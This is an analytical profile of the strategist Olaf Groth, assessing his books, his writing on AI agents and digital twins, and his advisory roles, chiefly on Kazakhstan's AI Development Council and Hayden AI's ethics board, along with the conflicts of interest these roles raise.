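Others have reached the same idea independently. *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines* (Harvard Business Review, 2021), by the philosopher Carissa Véliz, calls for randomised trials for a different reason. A predictive algorithm can make its own predictions come true. For example, a bank that refuses loans to people with low scores may push them into the financial trouble that the scores predicted. A trial can help separate causes from correlations. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports that by the start of 2023 a growing number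 of people wanted regulators to examine AI before it reached the market. It also devotes a chapter to the difficulties of the FDA model.

### The Great Remobilization

Groth wrote *The Great Remobilization: Strategies and Designs for a Smarter Global Future* (MIT Press, 2023) with Esposito and Tse. It grew out of webinars they held during the COVID-19 pandemic. They argue that the world economy had become fragile in many places at once, and that leaders should use the disruption to redesign it instead of restoring it to what it was.

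Groth and his co-authors sort the sources of disruption into "six Cs": COVID, cognitive technologies (mainly AI), cybersecurity, crypto, climate change and China. AI connects the rest, because it affects how governments and companies deal with all of them. The list is easy to remember, but it mixes a disease, a country and a type of financial asset. It also doesn't rank them, so a manager with a limited budget would still have to work out which to worry about first.

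Groth's leadership model has three parts. "Zeroth principles thinking" means asking whether the basic logic of an industry or institution still holds, before reasoning from its usual assumptions. "Foresight and systems diagnostics" means looking for the places where a system could break. "Empathy across tribes and clubs" means being able to work with groups that no longer trust each other. In his 2023 interview with Adam Mendler, Groth added that leaders should build networks that can grow and adapt quickly. This advice is sensible but hard to test, because someone would have to compare leaders who use the model with similar leaders who don't.

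The book won a medal in the 2024 Axiom Business Book Awards and was a finalist for the 2024 PROSE Awards, which American publishers give to professional and scholarly books. Thinkers50, which ranks management thinkers, shortlisted its authors for the 2023 Strategy Award. The awarding bodies list all three results.

The best-known review, which Ted Ladd wrote for Forbes in January 2024, is less useful as evidence because it isn't independent. Ladd is a professor at Hult, where Groth was still an adjunct.

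### Agents and twins

In 2025 Groth co-wrote two articles arguing that when companies get little out of AI, the trouble is usually in the organisation. In May he, Straube and Jöran Altenberg published "AI Initiatives Don't Fail – Organizations Do" on the website of the *California Management Review*. They recommend "sandboxes", protected settings where employees can experiment with AI without putting the business at risk. A month later, Groth, Kalia and Straube wrote in *Why AI needs smart investment pathways to ensure a sustainable impact* that many AI investments fail because companies don't know what value they expect, plan badly and don't track the returns.

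This may well be right, but it is also a convenient conclusion for Cambrian Futures, which sells companies help with preparing for AI. A tool that works in a sandbox can still fail when used with real customers, old software and employees who didn't volunteer to test it.

The most ambitious of the recent articles is "How to Run the World: Architecting the Agentic Twin Economy", which Groth, Straube and Zehr published in *California Management Review Insights* in December 2025. Its central term combines "AI agent" and "digital twin". An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. A digital twin is a computer model of something real, such as a factory or a power grid, that is kept up to date with live data. In an agentic twin economy, AI agents would therefore use digital twins to run the things the twins represent. In a port, for example, an agent could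 test several ways of unloading a delayed ship on the model, then direct the cranes.

This differs greatly from Groth's earlier view of AI. In 2019 he told Tufts Now that machines could not develop theories or strategies and could only calculate faster than people. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks on their own, so he had good reason to change his mind. His emphasis has also shifted from who should have a say in the rules for AI, his main question in 2018, to "architecting" an economy, which is a job for the people who design its systems.

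The best objection comes from Groth's earlier work. A model of an economy learns from what people have done, so it misses their new priorities, just as the self-driving car misses its owner's. An agent that runs the economy from such a model could hold a society to its past choices. Groth told BreakerMag in 2018 that people need political debate to make up their minds, and that they would lose the ability to do so if smart machines pre-empted that debate.

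## Whom does he advise, and what came of it?

Groth's best-documented advisory role is on Kazakhstan's Council for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, which the country's president chairs. He also lists work for three other governments, several companies, the World Economic Forum and the IEEE, an engineers' association. Some of these organizations confirm his role, but for others the only evidence is his own biography.

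### Kazakhstan's AI council

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev announced the council in January 2025, at a meeting with AI experts in Abu Dhabi. His office reported in *The Head of State held a meeting with experts* (Akorda, 2025) that engineers, researchers and entrepreneurs would draw up recommendations for national AI policy. The council can therefore only advise the government.

Tokayev formally set up the council in May 2025. Groth was in the country that month, and on 28 May he discussed AI strategy with researchers at Nazarbayev University's AI institute. The institute (ISSAI, 2025) says a local foundation organised the visit with help from the head of a firm called Jas Ventures. It is unclear whether the visit led to Groth's seat on the council.

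Kazakhstan's Artificial Intelligence Development Council first met in Astana on 1 October 2025. Akorda's *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev held the first meeting of the Council* (2025) lists Groth among the speakers, as chief executive of Cambrian Futures. The others included the computer scientist John Hopcroft, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese AI company 01.ai, and the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates. Marabai's Euronews report, *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, names Groth as a council member. Cambrian Futures' own notice, *Dr. Olaf Groth addresses the Artificial Intelligence Development Council of Kazakhstan* (2025), puts the meeting in Almaty, which is probably a mistake.

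Akorda doesn't report what Groth said, but he posted a video of the full speech on Instagram. A sponsored article in the San Mateo Daily Journal, *A World-Renowned Strategist, Olaf Groth, Maps How the Country Can Lead*, also gives his main points and quotes him at some length. Because the article is an advertisement for the Kazakh financial group Freedom Holding and its founder, it isn't evidence of what Kazakhstan has achieved.

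Groth set out three priorities for Kazakhstan. It should use its uranium and other minerals, farmland, scientific tradition and position on trade routes to attract foreign AI partners. It should form "compute alliances" that link Kazakh AI centres with networks and companies in Europe, the United States, the Gulf and China. It should also carry out its plans with discipline, by choosing people on merit, managing programmes tightly and setting milestones based on evidence.

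He also wanted a coherent system of AI rules, based in the president's office, given legitimacy by parliament and enforced through the rule of law. This is the most delicate part of his advice, because Kazakhstan's president holds most of the power and its parliament rarely opposes him.

The second meeting, on the digital economy, took place in Almaty on 4 May 2026. Akorda's *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev held the second meeting of the AI Development Council* (2026) names Groth among the keynote speakers but again doesn't report his speech. GITEX's *2nd Meeting of Kazakhstan’s Council for Artificial Intelligence Development*, a page from the trade fair held alongside the meeting, describes a closed-door session. Groth's firm, Cambrian Futures, published a short promotional note, *Inside Kazakhstan’s AI Power Room*, which doesn't include his recommendations either.

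It is not clear whether Groth attended the third meeting, on 2 October 2026, but the Astana Times still called him a council member in an interview published the day before, *AI Could Make Kazakhstan Regional Orchestrator, Says AI Strategist Olaf Groth* (Kemelova, 2026). He said in the interview that "AI is statecraft" and that governments gain credibility by using AI in their own services. He also proposed a Central Asian data accord, under which countries in the region would trade data with safeguards for privacy and national security, and Kazakhstan's AI would drive the market.

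The neighbours might not like this arrangement, because they would supply data while Kazakhstan gained the central position. Uzbekistan, which has nearly twice as many people, could reasonably ask why it shouldn't have that position.

### What Kazakhstan has done since

Kazakhstan has moved quickly on AI. An AI law came into force in January 2026, the government adopted a national strategy in June, and a Digital Code took effect in July, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips. The government is also building a "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city, with a planned investment of $10 billion. The AI minister hopes to bring the first 186 megawatts into service in 2027.

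Much of this was under way before Groth addressed the council. Tokayev had created the AI ministry in September 2025, the AI law was already in parliament, and the first supercomputer was running. It is less clear whether the council's advice led to the country's new AI university. In May 2026 Tokayev said it came directly from the council's decisions, but he had ordered the plans for it himself when he addressed the first meeting. Members may have suggested it to him beforehand, though nothing public shows that they did.

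The closest match with Groth's advice is on computing. He had named the Emirati company G42 as a possible partner, and Bulatkulova (2026) reports in *Tokayev Discusses Major AI and Data Center Projects with Global Technology Leaders* that Tokayev discussed a role for G42 in the Data Center Valley a year later. But G42's chief AI officer had attended the Abu Dhabi meeting in January 2025, so Tokayev didn't need Groth to introduce him to the company.

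Kazakhstan has also joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI and supply chains, and the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization. When RUSI published its commentary in October 2026, no other country belonged to both. This fits Groth's advice to seek partners on all sides, but Kazakhstan has balanced between larger powers since independence and needs technology from both the United States and China.

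There has been less progress on disciplined execution, which Groth had identified as a weakness. In May 2026 Tokayev told the government that it should "finally" introduce a baseline accounting system across all state agencies, and asked for a full picture of what digital projects had returned. In October he complained that promising industrial AI projects passed their trials but were then held up by approvals, repeated testing and procurement.

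No public source links a particular decision to Groth. Such a link would be hard to find even if he had been influential, because the council has more than a dozen foreign members.

At the first meeting, Tokayev ordered a national system of digital profiles that would record students' academic history and strengths, and AI that would use them to suggest courses and careers. This conflicts with the argument of *Solomon's Code*, in which Groth and Nitzberg had warned that such systems have data on what people have done but not on who they would like to become. A teenager with poor marks in mathematics may still want to be an engineer, and may work much harder because of it. Groth was at the meeting, but the sponsored article's account of his speech doesn't mention this warning.

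The council has since received a task closer to Groth's older work on AI governance. At the third meeting, Tokayev praised a voluntary agreement on safe AI that President Trump and the heads of large technology companies had signed in Washington, and suggested it as the basis for a UN treaty. He told the council to prepare proposals for Kazakhstan to present at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, according to Bulatkulova (2026), in *Tokayev Urges AI-Driven Industrial Transformation, Proposes ‘Washington Model’ for Global AI Governance*. If Kazakhstan publishes the proposals, readers can compare them with Groth's own proposal for a charter.

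### Malaysia, the Emirates and Germany

The evidence for his other government roles is much thinner. The claim that he advises Malaysia's government rests on his biographies. Groth lists advisory work for the National AI Office, which coordinates the country's AI policy, and according to ADIA Lab's profile, he sits on an AI council serving the prime minister. He also holds an honorary post at a Malaysian university, but that doesn't show that he advises the government.

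Groth has reportedly worked for the prime minister's office of the United Arab Emirates. KEZAD Group's notice confirms that he spoke in Abu Dhabi in October 2022 and lists the UAE among the countries where he had worked, but it doesn't mention the prime minister's office.

Groth also says that he gave feedback on Germany's AI strategy. He may mean the assessment that he and his colleagues published in the third part of their study for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation. There is no sign that the government asked for that assessment. If he means separate advice to officials, only his own account supports it.

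### The World Economic Forum and the IEEE

An older profile on the World Economic Forum's website lists Groth as a member of its Global Expert Network. The Forum is a Swiss foundation best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. Members of such networks typically comment on drafts, contribute articles or speak at events. They can't make commitments on behalf of the Forum, which itself has no power to make laws.

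His firm's biography also lists the "Global Alliance for AI Governance (AIGA)". The World Economic Forum's *Cathy Li*, a profile of the executive who oversees the alliance, gives its official name as the AI Governance Alliance, which fits the abbreviation better. The alliance brings together companies, governments, universities and civil society groups to develop policy frameworks and safety measures, which governments don't have to adopt. Membership is not very exclusive, since the alliance has over 600 members from more than 460 organisations, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *World Economic Forum*.

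The World Economic Forum's current profile of Groth mentions neither the network nor the alliance, perhaps only because the profile is short. Cambrian Futures writes that he "has been" a member, which leaves open whether he still is.

Groth also moderates discussions at the Forum's summer meeting in China, which alternates between Dalian and Tianjin. The job gives him contact with executives and officials but no say in what they decide.

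His biography also lists him as a contributor to the IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. The IEEE publishes technical standards that companies can choose to follow. Hundreds of people contributed to the initiative's guidelines, and Groth doesn't say which part he worked on, so it is unclear how much he added.

### Hayden AI and other companies

Hayden AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2019, has confirmed that Groth joined two of its boards. Both announcements are undated, but they use the name Cambrian.ai for his firm, which had dropped that name by October 2022. Hayden AI makes bus-mounted camera systems that detect vehicles blocking bus lanes, bus stops and bike lanes, and cities use the recordings to fine drivers.

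Hayden AI has an advisory board and an ethics board. On the advisory side, the company stresses Groth's experience in global strategy and new ventures in *Hayden AI Welcomes Olaf Groth, Ph.D.* The ethics board advises the company on developing its technology, with particular attention to the effects on communities. Ansgar Koene, an AI ethics specialist at the accounting firm EY, leads the ethics board. He is outside the company's chain of command, and anyone inside or outside the company can take concerns to him, according to Hayden AI's announcement of the board's new members.

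Such a board has plenty to discuss. A system that misreads a parking sign can fine hundreds of people who did nothing wrong, and some will pay because contesting a fine takes time. The cameras also pass many people and cars that have broken no rule, so the company has to decide what to record and how long to keep it. Because the cameras travel with the buses, drivers who park badly on busy bus routes are more likely to be fined than those who park just as badly elsewhere.

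The board's power is less clear. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* contrasts Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, with a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leaders. Hayden AI's board offers "expert guidance", so it seems closer to Microsoft's. An independent lead makes it easier for people to raise a problem, but the company can still ignore the advice.

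Groth's two roles also have competing aims. A strategy adviser helps a company grow, while an ethics board member may have to tell it to delay a product or turn down a contract. One person can do both honestly, and knowing the business may make the ethical advice more practical. But start-ups often pay advisers in shares, and one who holds shares loses money if the company grows more slowly. Neither announcement mentions whether or how Hayden AI pays him.

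Groth lists four other companies: EchoTwin, Astrum Drive Technologies, the American oil refiner Phillips 66 and Globalstar. His older World Economic Forum profile puts him on Phillips 66's innovation advisory board and on the advisory board of Caruma, a start-up that made AI for cars, but the text reads as if he supplied it. His first corporate employer had a business in Globalstar, the satellite-phone system, so that connection may date from the 1990s. None of these companies has confirmed his role in the way Hayden AI has.

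### Teaching, selling advice and counselling governments

Combining these jobs has advantages. Groth can tell his students how officials and executives actually make decisions about AI, which they would struggle to learn from published strategies. Governments get an adviser who has seen similar projects succeed or fail elsewhere. Groth also gets considerable access to senior leaders. The Caspian Post's *President Tokayev Launches AI Council to Drive Kazakhstan’s Tech-Fueled Future* reports that Kazakhstan's president and prime minister both attended the first council meeting.

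The same access is valuable to Cambrian Futures. Groth spoke to the council as the firm's chief executive, and the firm advertises his appearances on its website. Consultants help governments with the kinds of things he recommends, such as better governance structures and more use of AI in public services. He therefore has a commercial interest in his advice, though it may still be right.

Other members of the council have more direct interests. Kai-Fu Lee helped Kazakhstan create one of its language models, and staff at the country's sovereign wealth fund can build AI agents on his platform, as Samruk-Kazyna's *The second meeting of the Council for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. No comparable deal between Kazakhstan and Cambrian Futures is public, but the firm doesn't name its government clients, so outsiders can't rule one out.

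Marabai also reports that the Kazakh government pledged to fund fellowships for council members at their home universities. Groth has praised Kazakhstan's progress in the Astana Times. If he or Berkeley accepted such money, he should disclose it when he offers such praise. It is not publicly known whether either accepted any.

The sponsored article in the San Mateo Daily Journal shows how others can benefit from Groth's roles. It introduces him as a professor at Berkeley's Haas School of Business, describes his advice to Kazakhstan, then presents Freedom Holding's work with Amazon's cloud business as an example of that advice in practice. Berkeley's name makes the advertisement look more independent than it is. There is no evidence that Freedom Holding paid Groth or that he approved the text, and he can't control every use of a public speech.
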